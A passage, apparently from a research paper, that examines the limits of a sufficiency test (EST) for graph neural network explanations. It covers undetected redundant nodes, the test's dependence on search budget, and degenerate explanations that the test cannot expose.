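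EST also can't detect redundant edges or nodes. Adding an edge or node to an explanation leaves fewer subgraphs that contain the explanation, so with a full search the largest change can only stay the same or fall. The whole graph always scores 0, which is why EST accepted all of GSAT's explanations on SST2P. *On the Limits of Sufficient Explanations* (2026) shows more generally that an explanation can always pass a deletion test for sufficiency, but passing can be "completely vacuous".

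The result also depends on the search budget. For GSAT on RBGV, the rejection rate rose from about half with 50 draws to about 65% with 1,000, while the other tests did not benefit or levelled off at around 17%. The benefit of extra draws depends on the graph. If a graph has 60 red nodes and 40 blue ones, a random draw contains more blue nodes than red about 1.8% of the time, so 50 draws have a 59% chance of exposing the green node. With 70 red and 30 blue, the chance per draw is below 0.1%, and even 1,000 draws have less than a 2% chance of exposing it. A larger budget can never improve the score, but it can worsen it, so EST scores are comparable only if they use the same budget.

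Even a full search would not catch every degenerate explanation, because EST can only remove parts of the input. If a graph has red nodes but no blue ones, none of its subgraphs has a blue majority, so the model predicts "negative" for all of them. The green node then gets a perfect EST of 0 and is also a prime implicant in this graph. Azzolin and colleagues leave open whether prime implicants can be degenerate, and this case suggests that they can. Adding a few blue nodes would reveal what the model is counting, but the test would then have to allow graphs that are not subgraphs of the input.
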